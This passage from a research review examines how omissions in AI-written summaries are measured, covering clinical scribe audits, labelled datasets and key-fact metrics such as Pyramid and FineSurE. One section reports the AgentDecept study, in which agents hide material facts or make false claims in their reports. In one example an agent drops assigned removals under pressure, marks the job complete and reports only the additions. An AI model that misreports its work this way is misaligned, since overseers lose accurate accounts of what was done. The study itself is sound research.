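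The reviewers may have been right to reject so many. GPT-5.5, which was partly checking its own verdicts, re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions. It judged that 65% were immaterial or not required in that kind of note, 25% concerned facts that appeared elsewhere in the note, and 7.5% were real omissions that the reviewers should have kept. A physician on the research team checked ten of the rejections, agreed with the reviewers on eight, and reached no verdict on the other two. But in another test, two clinicians looked at 13 rejected findings of various kinds that the reviewers had rated important, and considered every one a real failure. The rejected findings seem to include many real but arguable faults, and the count depends on whether those are included.

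Fox and colleagues measured the effect of strictness by having Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the proposed errors again, this time with a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Strict review can't be the whole explanation, because only 28.2% of the upheld errors were omissions even under the lenient instruction. In the same sample, omissions were 31.1% of the proposed errors before review. Only one of the eleven targeted searches looked for missing facts, so most of the proposed errors were of other kinds. A doctor who checked the transcript for facts missing from the note would produce a different list of errors.

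Counts of unsupported statements also depend on whether inferences count as supported. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences were accepted. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-4o's summaries of 31 calls about heart attack patients. Raters marked even clinically sound inferences as hallucinations because nobody had stated them on the call.

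### Why the figures don't combine into one rate

Even with a shared standard of review, the audits would use different units. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, Williams and colleagues counted summaries with at least one error, and the scribe audits reported each type as a share of all errors. The same summaries can give very different results depending on the unit. Suppose that five of ten summaries each omit six important facts, and the other five each contain one false statement. Each kind of error then affects 50% of the summaries, but omissions make up 30 of the 35 errors, or 86%. So the close result in the emergency department and the high omission shares in the scribe audits don't necessarily conflict.

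At least two of the results are similar when both are expressed as a share of notes. In a clinic pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues also cite, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one omission that survived review. The methods were so different that the match could be a coincidence, but by this measure the census is less of an outlier than its 23.1% share suggests.

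The audits also differed in their standards for what a summary should contain. Williams and colleagues let the reviewers judge what was relevant, while Singh and colleagues decided in advance with their 72 fields. Wrenn and colleagues' raters noted missing test results, history and examination findings that would have helped the receiving team, but often praised the summaries for leaving out unimportant talk. Two raters scored each summary on eight qualities, including thoroughness, and their average agreement was only 0.19, where 0 is chance. One rater, who gave unusually low scores, most often commented on missing information that could have changed treatment.

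The number of omissions found also depends on the search method. Lin and colleagues tested two omission detectors on the same 25 hospital summaries, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suggestions from each detector for each summary. The first detector found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, and the second found 3.3. Neither figure is a full count, because the clinicians saw only the top suggestions.

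Other studies check whether summaries include a single important fact. Outside medicine, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (September 2026) found that 19 of 20 AI summaries of a crash video left out the collision. This 95% omission rate for one event can't be averaged with rates that measure the share of all relevant facts missing from a set of summaries.

Comparisons within a study are safer, because the same people usually looked for both kinds of error in the same summaries. Omissions were much more common than commission errors in the work of Asgari, Kahl, Biro, Anderson and Kernberg. The two were about equally common in GPT-4's emergency summaries and in the Stanford pilot, if inaccuracies count as commission errors. Commission errors were clearly more common only in GPT-3.5's emergency summaries and in the census, where most of the searches looked for something other than missing facts. These results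 are good evidence that omissions are a major class of error in medical summaries, and often the largest, but they don't support any particular ratio and provide little evidence about summaries of news, meetings or books.

Models may also improve on false statements without improving much on omissions. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share of emergency summaries with a hallucination fell by 22 percentage points and the share with an inaccuracy by 26, but the share with an omission fell by only three. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may differ. GPT-4's summaries were also about a third shorter, with a median of 235 words against 370, which may have led to some of the omissions.

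## How are datasets with labelled omissions built, and what do they show?

To test whether a program can find omissions, researchers need summaries in which they already know what is missing. They can get these labels by comparing each summary with a human-written reference, by asking experts to check it against the source, or by removing a fact from a complete summary. Each method limits what the labels can show, because a reference may be incomplete, experts may overlook omissions, and the facts researchers remove may differ from those models leave out.

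### Comparing a summary with a reference

Zou and colleagues built OLDS (Omission Labels for Dialogue Summarization) from five existing collections of everyday chats, emails, meetings and customer service exchanges. Each conversation already had a reference summary. Six models wrote new summaries, and a program then labelled the lines of conversation whose content each new summary had left out. It worked in three steps:

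1. Find the lines that each summary draws on, by choosing the set of lines whose words best match the summary. The program does this once for the reference and once for the model's summary.
2. Label the lines that only the reference draws on. If both summaries draw on a line, label it anyway if the reference uses a word from it that the model's summary lacks.
3. If several labelled lines have the same missing words, keep only the earliest.

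In the conversation about May's depression, the program labels two lines as omissions: line 3, where Adam says he is worried, and line 15, where Karen says she has a friend who is a psychologist. Both summaries mention the friend, so the first step counts line 15 as covered, but the word comparison then finds that "psychologist" is missing.

The program matches words literally. If the model's summary had called the friend a therapist, the program would still have labelled line 15, because "therapist" doesn't appear in that line.

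Three annotators checked the labels for 1,000 summaries, 200 from each collection. They were told to reject a set of labels if it missed a critical line or included a redundant or uninformative one, and on average they accepted 95.4% of the sets. This is good evidence that the program can find what the reference has and the model's summary lacks, but weaker evidence that the references contained everything important.

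At least 70% of summaries from models pretrained on large amounts of general text had an omission, rising to almost 90% for meetings and customer service exchanges. But the models tested (BART, T5, Pegasus and a plain Transformer) date from 2020 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. The labelling standard was also strict, as a single missing word could count as an omission.

Zou and colleagues then trained detectors to find the omitted lines without seeing the reference. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were around 50% in most collections and 41% for meetings, where only 8% of lines were omissions.

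Omissions by better summarizers were harder to detect. On one collection of chats, the strongest detector scored 55.9% on summaries by the plain Transformer, the weakest summarizer, but only 38.4% on those by BART-large, one of the best. The paper's explanation is that a good summarizer has already included the obvious facts, so the ones it misses are also hard for a detector to recognize. If that also holds for newer models, detectors will become less reliable as summarizers improve.

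Part of the gap in F1 may come from the scoring. Better summaries have fewer omitted lines, and an equally good detector usually gets a lower F1 when its targets are rarer. The share of omitted words that the detector recovered fell much less, from 67.4% for the Transformer to 61.2% for BART-large. The finding probably holds, but the difference in difficulty may be smaller than the F1 scores suggest.

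The labels also helped to repair summaries. In another experiment, a model received a conversation and a flawed summary of it, and had to produce a summary close to the reference. It did significantly better when the omitted lines were marked. On two of the collections, a small T5 model given these markings produced better summaries than the originals from the much larger BART-large.

This is a best case, because the labels came from the same reference that the rewrite had to match, so the model could see which parts of the conversation the reference's author had used. When Zou and colleagues added errors to the labels, marking a line wrongly did more damage than failing to mark one. A detector used for repair therefore needs a low false-alarm rate, even if that means missing some omissions.

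Lin and colleagues update this approach by using a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare meanings instead of matching words. They also train a second model on the labels to predict which sentences of a new hospital record a clinician would include. Because this model learns from thousands of summaries, one clinician's oversight affects it less, although it would still learn any habit that most clinicians share. Given one sentence that belongs in the summary and one that doesn't, it ranks them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini prompted to judge importance directly.

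Those percentages are measured against GPT-5-mini's labels, which are noisy. GPT-5-mini's agreement with the two clinicians was 0.454 and 0.414, well below the 0.647 between the clinicians. In 58 cases both clinicians disagreed with GPT-5-mini's label, but a third annotator agreed with it in 26 of them, so many of the disputed sentences may be borderline. Other researchers can't check the labels because the hospital's records are confidential.

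### Asking experts to check

Experts may validate a dataset without having found any of its omissions themselves. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents a French dataset that surgeons helped to check. Privacy rules prevented the use of real medical reports, so the team altered the details in 50 anonymized ones and had GPT-4 write 15 variants of each. After discarding the shortest, they had 674 reports averaging 353 words.

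GPT-4 then wrote two summaries of each report, one from the full text and one from a copy with about half the sentences removed at random. The dataset labels the first summary complete and the second incomplete. Two surgeons classified 90 report-summary pairs without seeing these labels, and their answers matched 95% of the labels.

The surgeons confirmed that the summaries labelled incomplete were noticeably incomplete. They didn't mark which facts were missing, so the dataset can't be used to check whether a detector has found the right one. Removing half the sentences is also drastic, and the labels are reliable largely because the resulting omissions are so big. Oukelmoun and colleagues explain that smaller cuts often led to minor omissions or none at all, which would have made the labels less reliable.

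The same paper introduces a detector, EmbedKDECheck, which runs on an ordinary computer without a language model. It represents every word as a point in a space where words used in similar ways lie close together. It then places a small bell curve over each word of the summary and averages the curves to measure how densely the summary covers each part of the space. A word from the report gets a high omission score if few summary words lie near it, and the highest word score is the summary's overall score.

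In the paper's example, the report reads "The patient underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection", and the summary reads "The patient underwent surgery". "Hepatectomy" (removal of part or all of the liver) and "infection" both fall in sparse regions, so the detector flags them.

On the French dataset, EmbedKDECheck found 88% of the incomplete summaries, and 93% of the summaries it flagged were incomplete, for an F1 of 91%. Two methods that prompted GPT-4 to look for omissions found 99%, but only 68% of their flags were correct.

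Lin and colleagues point out that EmbedKDECheck doesn't model clinical importance, so an unusual word about something trivial could score as high as a diagnosis. The method may also struggle with small omissions. Karkehabadi and colleagues tried an English adaptation on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in a single fact, and it scored 0.501, where 0.5 is chance. This isn't a direct test of the French result, because the system had been adapted and the language and subject were different. But a method that detects large uncovered areas could easily miss a single fact, and Oukelmoun and colleagues themselves warn that subtle omissions may be a problem.

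Experts have also labelled omissions that models made on their own. In a review by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians checked omissions suggested by the team's own detector. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of them, but both confirmed only 71. Twenty-four of the 25 hospital summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed.

So nearly all these summaries probably lacked something important, although the clinicians often disagreed about what. The study did not measure how readily they would confirm a false suggestion, because it included no decoys, such as facts already in the summary. Each suggestion came with a model-written explanation of its context, which may have influenced the clinicians' judgments.

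The clinicians saw only a shortlist of sentences because each admission had about 580, and reading them all would have cost too much. The fifty doctors who checked GPT-4's notes for Asgari and colleagues went through the transcripts sentence by sentence, but these averaged only about 110 sentences.

The census of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues provides labels for notes from commercial products, but models did nearly all the labelling. A physician on the team checked a random sample of 21 verified errors and upheld 20, and a clinician with no other role in the study upheld all 12 in a separate sample. These samples covered errors of every kind, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the omission labels. The released data includes transcript quotations for each error but not the notes, because the products' terms on republication differ. Other researchers can therefore see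 what a note is said to omit but cannot check the note itself.

### Removing a fact on purpose

If researchers remove a fact from a text themselves, they know exactly what is missing and can compare the flawed text with an otherwise identical one.

It is difficult to plant an omission without introducing other defects. Karkehabadi and colleagues made their 80 pairs by applying fixed rules to reference summaries of meetings. An automated audit later found defects in 12 of the pairs, such as a replacement in the middle of a word, and marked 16 more for human review. Many of the edits also make a statement vaguer instead of removing a fact completely. For example, one changed "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "a large share of primary schools". The set therefore mostly tests the loss of details and qualifiers.

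Fox and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes for their paper on LLM judges. In 298 pairs, one note lacks a fact that the other contains. The remaining 202 have added or altered content, for comparison. The researchers work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and their paper recommends a detection method they designed. They have released the pairs, the prompts and the judges' responses.

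The benchmark starts from transcripts of consultations. Some are of clinicians talking to actors playing patients, and the team wrote the rest. For each transcript, a model that has not seen any note writes a *fact sheet*, which lists the facts a complete note should contain and gives a supporting quotation from the transcript for each. Further model checks test whether the transcript supports each fact, whether the fact matters clinically, and whether any information came from outside the transcript.

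The team could test this method on consultations they had written, because those came with fact sheets made by their authors. The model recovered 646 of 650 facts, but its sheets averaged 42 required facts, compared with 24 in the authors' sheets. So the team kept only the facts without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient. This lowered the averages for the different groups of consultations to between 25 and 33, still above the authors' average.

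Recordings with actors were harder than scripts. At first, 19 of 57 fact sheets failed the checks, partly because the model had stated garbled speech recognition output as fact. After several corrections to the prompt, the input and the rules for discarding items, only four failed.

A model next repaired the clinician's note so that it agreed with the transcript and fact sheet, and another located every mention of each fact in the repaired note. The team could then delete one fact and control how much of it survived. The main test set has 293 omissions at three levels:

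| What survives | Omissions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 |
| A fragment of the original statement or its immediate neighbour | 86 |
| A full second mention, usually under another heading | 57 |

For example, if the footbridge report described the corroded cable under both "Findings" and "Recommendations", deleting the description only from "Findings" would leave the one in "Recommendations" intact.

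Removing a fact completely was the hardest. Two models from different companies checked each attempt, with a further check if they disagreed, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed. Of the 55 failures, 29 still contained the fact in some form and 28 no longer read naturally (some had both problems). One attempt from an earlier version of the benchmark left a trace of the fact in the doctor's impression, which still described the findings as pointing to "a chest-wall origin".

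Some attempts failed because of repetition, and others because the target bundled several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history, that were hard to delete without damaging something else. Attempts that deliberately left a trace did better, with 114 of 151 passing.

A benchmark that includes only complete removals will therefore favour facts that a note states once. That would leave out many important facts, since about half of the critical details marked in the fact sheets as easy for a scribe to get wrong appeared more than once in the note.

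The researchers chose what to delete from notes originally written by people, so the planted omissions don't show which facts a model tends to leave out. Each flawed note has one planted error, whereas real notes often have several. When Fox and colleagues ran their own detector on notes from commercial scribes, it flagged an average of 2.0 facts per note as absent, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. A physician on the team checked samples of the material, but no independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions would count as failures in practice.

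### Errors in the reference notes

Fox and colleagues repaired the clinicians' notes because an audit had found serious problems with them. A model compared 98 notes from two public collections with the transcripts of their consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, which is one that could change the patient's care or how someone understood the case. The 53 British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies, and the 45 American notes averaged 7.1. In one consultation a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

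The material discrepancies included 310 missing facts in the British notes and 185 in the American notes, or about six and four per note.

These numbers depend on a single model applying a strict standard. The British notes are brief by design, so they can legitimately leave out much of a consultation. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that the usual way of evaluating notes is inadequate. But even if a more lenient reviewer dismissed half the missing facts, an average note would still lack two or three that mattered.

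Omissions and mistakes in a reference are a serious problem for labels based on it. If the clinician's note and the model's summary both leave out an allergy, a detector that correctly reports the omission is marked as raising a false alarm. Mistakes in the reference can also make a correct summary look incomplete. If the note wrongly records a definite contusion, a summary that correctly leaves the diagnosis open may appear to have omitted something.

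The detectors that Zou and colleagues trained may therefore have been right in some cases that were scored as errors. The audit didn't cover the summaries in OLDS, though, and the effect there could be small, because a person summarizing a short chat has less to overlook than a doctor writing up a consultation.

Fact sheets built from transcripts probably overcount omissions, because they include more than most clinicians would write down. They are better for testing whether a detector can find a particular missing fact than for estimating how many omissions a normal note contains.

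### Gaps in the labelled data

| Dataset | Source texts | Who wrote the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (OLDS) | Conversations, averaging about 120 to 1,150 words by collection | BART, T5, Pegasus and a plain Transformer |
| Oukelmoun and colleagues | Synthetic medical reports, averaging 353 words | GPT-4 |
| Lin and colleagues, clinician review | Hospital records, about 580 sentences each | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
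| Karkehabadi and colleagues | Meeting transcripts | People, with edits made by rules |
| Fox and colleagues, benchmark | Medical consultations | Mostly clinicians, with repairs and edits by models |
| Fox and colleagues, census | Medical consultations | Three commercial scribes |

Long reports are the most obvious gap in these datasets. The only sources here that run to hundreds of sentences and have expert labels are the hospital records, which are confidential and have labels only for shortlisted sentences. Readers depend most on summaries when the source is long, but long sources also take the most work to search fully for omissions.

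The labelled summaries also lag behind current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the newest model in the table known to have written the summaries. The commercial scribes' notes are from mid-2026, but the products came without version numbers. If better summarizers leave omissions that are harder to find, detectors will score higher on older summaries than on current ones.

None of these datasets records why a fact is missing. The closest labels come from a different task, in which AI agents report on their own work. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or editing a playlist. Each job put the agent under some pressure, such as a conflicting order from someone in authority or a tool that stopped working.

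The study labels a report *concealment* if the agent leaves out a material fact it already knew, and the report either implies that it is complete or should have disclosed the fact. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add and remove songs. It made the additions, then abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the job as complete and reported only the additions.

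Of the 414 misleading cases that Zhang and colleagues could classify by type, 69 were concealment and nearly all the others were false claims. GPT-6 Astra's seven classified cases were all false claims, and Claude Opus 5 had no misleading cases. The labels came from three votes by an LLM judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The true share of concealment may be higher, because most LLM judges on the benchmark by Fox and colleagues were much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

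The concealment label describes what the agent reported and doesn't establish intent. A reader can at least check the agent's log to see whether it had come across the fact before writing its report. The same check would reveal little about a document summarizer, which usually receives the whole source and has to leave most of it out.

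## How do key-fact checks measure what a summary leaves out?

A key-fact check compares a summary against a list of facts it should contain, so a missing fact lowers the score. People originally did these checks, but language models now do most of them.

### The Pyramid method

People who summarize the same text choose different content, and even the same person may choose differently on another day. Comparing a system's summary with a single human one can therefore penalize it for a reasonable choice. The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses several human summaries and treats content as more important when more of them include it.

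Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, give an example with six summaries about José Ignacio López, an executive who moved from General Motors to Volkswagen. Annotators look for pieces of information that recur across the summaries, however they are worded, and call each one a content unit. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that include it. All six mention the move, so it has a weight of 6, and three give the date, March 1993, so it has a weight of 3. The method is named for the usual shape of the results, with a few units at the top that every writer included and many at the bottom that only one did.

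To score a new summary, annotators add up the weights of its units and divide by the highest total possible for a summary with a set number of units. That number is the new summary's own unit count in the original version of the score, and the average unit count of the human summaries in the modified version.

The difference between the original and modified scores matters for omissions. Suppose four people summarize the footbridge report. All four include the corroded cable and one other key fact, three more facts appear in three summaries each, and the last three facts appear in one summary each. The average human summary has five facts, and the highest possible total for five facts is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 17. A system's summary that contains only the two facts all four people included has a total of 8. Its original score is 8/8 = 100%, because no two facts can total more than 8, but its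 modified score is 8/17 = 47%.

So the original score is a precision-type measure, and it misses omissions much as faithfulness metrics do. The modified score is a recall-type measure. In DUC 2005, a shared test of summarization systems, it also distinguished better between systems than the original, agreed more closely with other human judgements and was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes.

Because the facts are weighted, leaving out the cable lowers the modified score by 4/17, or 24 percentage points, while leaving out a minor detail that only one person mentioned lowers it by 6.

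### Checklists from a single reference summary

Collecting several human summaries of every text is expensive, and the widely used CNN/DailyMail collection has only one per news article. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), Bhandari, Gour and colleagues therefore dropped the weights. They broke each reference summary into short statements, about ten on average, and paid crowd workers to mark whether each one appeared in other summaries of the same article. The resulting dataset, REALSumm, covers 100 articles and 25 summarization systems.

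In one example, the reference summary of a football report yields 13 units, and a system's summary contains seven of them (54%). Four of those seven describe one result: Bayern Munich beat Porto, the score was 6–1, the match was in the Champions League, and it was played on a Tuesday. The missing units include Bayern reaching the semi-finals and Pep Guardiola being the manager. Without weights, these two omissions lower the score equally.

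Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) used a similar procedure in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* to build RoSE, a larger dataset that covers 28 systems and three collections of texts. Crowd workers judged summaries more consistently with a checklist than with an overall rating. Their agreement was 0.75 when they decided whether a summary contained a given unit, but only 0.22 when workers from the same pool rated from 1 to 5 how well summaries covered an article's important information.

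Those ratings also seem to have had little to do with the articles. Across 12 systems, they correlated at 0.93 with ratings that workers gave without seeing the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. So answers to a general question about coverage may mostly reflect whether people like how a summary looks.

### FineSurE

Song and colleagues designed FineSurE to have a language model do the checking, using two prompts. The first contains the source and the summary, and the model labels each summary sentence as correct or as having one of eight kinds of error. The second contains the key facts and the summary, but not the source. For each key fact, the model decides whether a reader could infer it from the summary and, if so, from which sentences. FineSurE then calculates three scores:

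- Faithfulness = sentences without an error ÷ all sentences in the summary
- Completeness = key facts found in the summary ÷ all key facts
- Conciseness = sentences that convey at least one key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary

The paper's example has a three-sentence summary and four key facts. One of the three sentences is factually correct, so faithfulness is 33%. The summary conveys three of the four key facts, so completeness is 75%. Two of the three sentences convey a key fact, so conciseness is 2/3, which the paper gives as 66%.

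Two sentences convey key facts, but only one sentence is correct, so at least one of those two contains an error. A key fact can therefore count as covered even when something else in its sentence is wrong.

Song and colleagues tested FineSurE on REALSumm with GPT-4 Turbo as the model. They compared it with ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score, and with G-Eval, which has GPT-4 rate a summary on a scale. The table gives each method's correlation with completeness scores calculated from the human labels.

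| Method | Scoring individual summaries | Ranking the 25 systems |
|---|---|---|
| FineSurE, human-written key facts | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| FineSurE, machine-made key facts | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| G-Eval | 0.31 | 0.91 |

FineSurE's advantage over G-Eval is large when judging individual summaries but small when ranking summarizers, probably because many of the errors in single ratings cancel out over 100 articles. Ratings might be enough for choosing between summarizers, but checking whether a particular summary is missing something requires the key facts.

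Much of the advantage of key-fact checks comes from the list itself. Rewording G-Eval's prompt to ask about completeness didn't help (its correlation was 0.30), but adding the human key facts raised the correlation to 0.55. The rest of the advantage presumably comes from judging each fact separately. Fox and colleagues, who used fact lists inside LLM judges of clinical notes, found instead that the separate verdicts contributed more than the list.

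The test favored FineSurE in two ways. The human completeness scores were based on the same key facts that FineSurE received, so the 0.69 measures how well GPT-4 Turbo matched facts to summaries, not whether those facts were the right ones. The machine-made key facts came from the human reference summary, not from the article. The 0.57 therefore doesn't measure how well FineSurE would work on a document nobody has summarized yet, which is when people most need an omission check.

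Later tests suggest that matching facts is now a fairly reliable step, though they used different texts. In *UniSumEval* (2024), language-model evaluators' agreement with people on completeness reached 0.68, but the best of them fell below 0.5 on texts about bookings. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compared seven newer models with human labels for 120 summaries and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 matched key facts much as people did.

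The most favourable figures come from *PULSAR* (2026), which tests a system that answers questions from business documents. Three experts re-marked an LLM judge's scores on 15 questions with 64 key facts. The judge's fact-by-fact scores correlated with the experts' at 0.94 to 0.98, and its completeness ratings from 1 to 5 correlated at 0.83 to 0.86. Fact-by-fact scoring was still better, but by much less than in 2024. However, the test was small and covered answers, not summaries, and a question makes it much clearer what a complete response should contain.

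### Finding the missing facts automatically

FineSurE needs a list of key facts to measure completeness. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) presents three methods that extract the facts automatically. Each takes a question, background texts and a model's answer, and calculates what share of the relevant facts in the texts the answer covers.

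The entailment-based method breaks the answer and the texts into short statements and discards any that a language model rates as not relevant enough to the question. The model then compares the remaining statements in pairs. A statement from the texts counts as covered if it follows from a statement in the answer, either directly or through a chain of other statements. This takes a lot of computing, since ten statements in the answer and 40 in the texts require 2,360 comparisons. The model also compares each pair without its context, which leads to mistakes.

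In the question-answering method, a model writes questions about the content of the answer and the texts, answers every question from each of them separately, and compares the results. This method needs fewer comparisons because it only compares answers to the same question. The model can also use the whole text when answering.

The third method, which Dejl and colleagues call end-to-end, puts everything into one prompt and has the model list the covered and missing facts.

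No existing dataset had the right labels for testing these methods, so the team adapted two collections of contradictory texts. In one example, the question is whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. One passage says it does, another says it doesn't, and the answer mentions only the first view. A good method should score this answer between 0 and 1. It should give 1 to an answer with both views and 0 to an answer with neither.

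The end-to-end method did best. With its best model, its scores agreed with the labels 85% of the time, compared with 81% for question answering. The entailment-based method did worse than both with all five models tested. The team also checked the lists of covered and missing facts by hand for 50 examples, without knowing which method had produced which list. The output was fully correct in 88% of cases for end-to-end, 66% for question answering and 48% for entailment. A single misplaced, duplicated or irrelevant fact made the whole output incorrect.

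The simple end-to-end method was less dependable in some respects. Its results varied more with the choice of model, and on the second collection, question answering beat it with three of the five models. Dejl and colleagues looked at a few of those cases and found that the end-to-end method sometimes failed to recognize a fact from a long text when the answer worded it differently. This is worrying for checking summaries, which usually reword long texts.

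The test was also much easier than finding omissions in a summary. Each example involved one contradiction about one question, whereas a hospital record may contain dozens of facts that matter for different reasons. To save computing, the team ran the methods on background texts that a model had condensed. If the model dropped a relevant fact, none of the methods could have detected that it was missing.

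The methods also give different completeness scores to the same answers. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, answers by the model gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.71 with the question-answering method and 0.83 with the end-to-end one. Dejl and colleagues think this is because the first method divides the texts into more facts. With both methods, gpt-oss-120b scored highest of five models and Qwen 2.5 72B scored lowest. So the scores can be useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that an answer contains 80% of what matters.

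### Changing the source instead of searching the summary

COVERAGE-TRACE is the detector by Karkehabadi and colleagues that alters a fact in the source instead of looking for it in the summary.

A language model can estimate the probability of each token of a summary, given the source and the tokens before it. For a summary S with T tokens and a source X, COVERAGE-TRACE averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

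L(S | X) = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T

It then replaces the chosen fact to make an altered source, X′, and scores the same summary again. The measure of coverage is the drop in likelihood:

Δ = L(S | X) − L(S | X′)

For example, suppose the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well, and the altered source says two thirds. A summary that contains "nearly three quarters" doesn't fit the altered source, so its likelihood should fall and Δ should be large. A summary that says only "a large share" fits both sources about equally well, so Δ should be close to zero. A small Δ therefore suggests an omission. The full version averages Δ over up to three replacements, such as two thirds, one half and one third.

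Karkehabadi and colleagues tested COVERAGE-TRACE and competing methods on their 80 pairs of meeting summaries with planted omissions. They report AUROC, which here is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen summary with an omission as more likely to have one than a randomly chosen complete summary. Chance is 0.5. COVERAGE-TRACE scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on which of four small open models estimated the probabilities. The best competing method, an entailment model that compares the fact with the summary, scored 0.640.

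Control tests show that the signal depends on the chosen fact. Giving each example a replacement meant for another one lowered the score almost to chance, as did deleting an unrelated passage. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so the carefully designed replacements may not be necessary.

But a further control exposed a serious weakness, as many summaries also became less likely when the team reworded the fact in the source without changing its meaning. In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" reversed the order of the complete summary and the one with the omission. When the team subtracted the effect of rewording, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, from 0.713 to 0.779 for the comparable version, which uses a single replacement.

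COVERAGE-TRACE therefore seems to partly measure whether the summary repeats the source's words, so it could count a fact as omitted when the summary states it in different words. The 80 pairs wouldn't show how often this happens, because each pair differs in only a few words.

COVERAGE-TRACE's lead over other methods is also less impressive than it looks, because several of the competitors were the team's own approximations of published systems. None used a leading language model to match facts, although FineSurE can use one. COVERAGE-TRACE also needs the probability of every token, which many commercial models don't provide.

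### The quality of the list

The usefulness of a score from any of these methods depends on the quality of its list of facts. REALSumm takes its lists from the highlights that accompany news articles, but such summaries may not contain what readers want. Liu and colleagues compared four systems, including GPT-3. Crowd workers rated GPT-3's summaries highest for covering the important information (3.76 out of 5), even though these contained the smallest share of the reference units (27%). The workers rated the reference summaries lowest, at 2.94.

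GPT-3's fluent style may have influenced the workers, who also preferred its summaries when they hadn't seen the articles. Alternatively, the highlights may be a poor guide to what matters in an article. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is even partly right, a method could reproduce REALSumm's labels perfectly and still miss important omissions. Some newer methods estimate importance separately, as Lin and colleagues do.

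### Padding

A summarizer can inflate a recall-type score by writing more. An extra sentence may add a key fact but can't remove one, so it never lowers completeness. Suppose the footbridge report has 40 sentences, eight of which state the key facts. A summary that copied the whole report would score 100% for both completeness and faithfulness.

FineSurE's conciseness score would reveal this, because only 8 of the 40 sentences convey a key fact, a score of 20%. But the score doesn't account for sentence length. If the summarizer joined the same text into eight very long sentences with one key fact in each, the summary would score 100% on all three measures.

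Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting words. If a summary has L words and the reference has R, and L is larger, they multiply the share of units found by e^((1 − L/R)/α), where α controls the strength of the penalty. This changes the order of some systems in RoSE:

| System | Average length in words | Units found | After length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSum | 77.6 | 44.5% | 34.9% |
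| BRIO | 69.6 | 44.0% | 37.2% |
| SimCLS | 62.9 | 40.5% | 36.0% |
| GLOBAL | 55.5 | 36.4% | 34.1% |

GSum finds the most units of these four, but falls behind both BRIO and SimCLS once length counts.

The right strength for the penalty depends on the reader. Liu and colleagues chose α so that scores no longer rose with length, which is a reasonable statistical rule but doesn't account for how much a missing fact matters. For the bridge's owner, reading a few unnecessary sentences is a much smaller problem than not knowing about the cable. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality, which lets readers weigh it against missing facts themselves. Another solution is a strict word limit, as in the DUC tests, because padding then takes up space that the summarizer needs for key facts.

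### Partly covered facts

Most of these methods record a fact as either present or absent, which works badly when a summary contains only part of it. In the football example, the reference says that Thomas Müller led the celebrations with a megaphone. The system's summary says that Bayern's players celebrated with supporters, but it gets no credit for either unit about Müller. Yet the crowd workers gave it full credit for the fact that Bayern progressed in the competition, though it never says so directly.

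Splitting facts into smaller ones allows partial credit. If the list has separate entries for the corrosion, its severity and which cable it affects, a summary that mentions only the corrosion gets one out of three. But the corroded cable then counts three times as much toward the score as a fact left whole. There is also no agreed point at which to stop splitting, and *QAPyramid* (2024) notes that the usual definition of an atomic unit remains ambiguous.

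COVERAGE-TRACE produces a graded score, but the score doesn't reliably measure how much of a fact survives. In one pair of summaries, the complete one said "two years" and the other said "several years", yet COVERAGE-TRACE ranked the vaguer one as covering the fact better.

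## Who decides which facts a summary should have kept?

A recall-type score depends on a list of facts that the summary should contain, and someone has to choose them. A sceptic could argue that this makes omission a matter of taste. Summaries are meant to leave things out, and if two sensible people would keep different facts, calling one person's choice an error only reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the list.

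People disagree about which facts a summary should keep. In *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026), a pilot study, annotators marked the statements in a text that they judged salient, and they agreed only moderately when their marks had to match exactly. Some of the disagreements were trivial, such as which of two near-identical statements to mark.

The study also illustrates why percentages can exaggerate agreement. About 90% of the statements weren't salient, so two people who each marked a random tenth of them would still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's *kappa*, which allows for chance:

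κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

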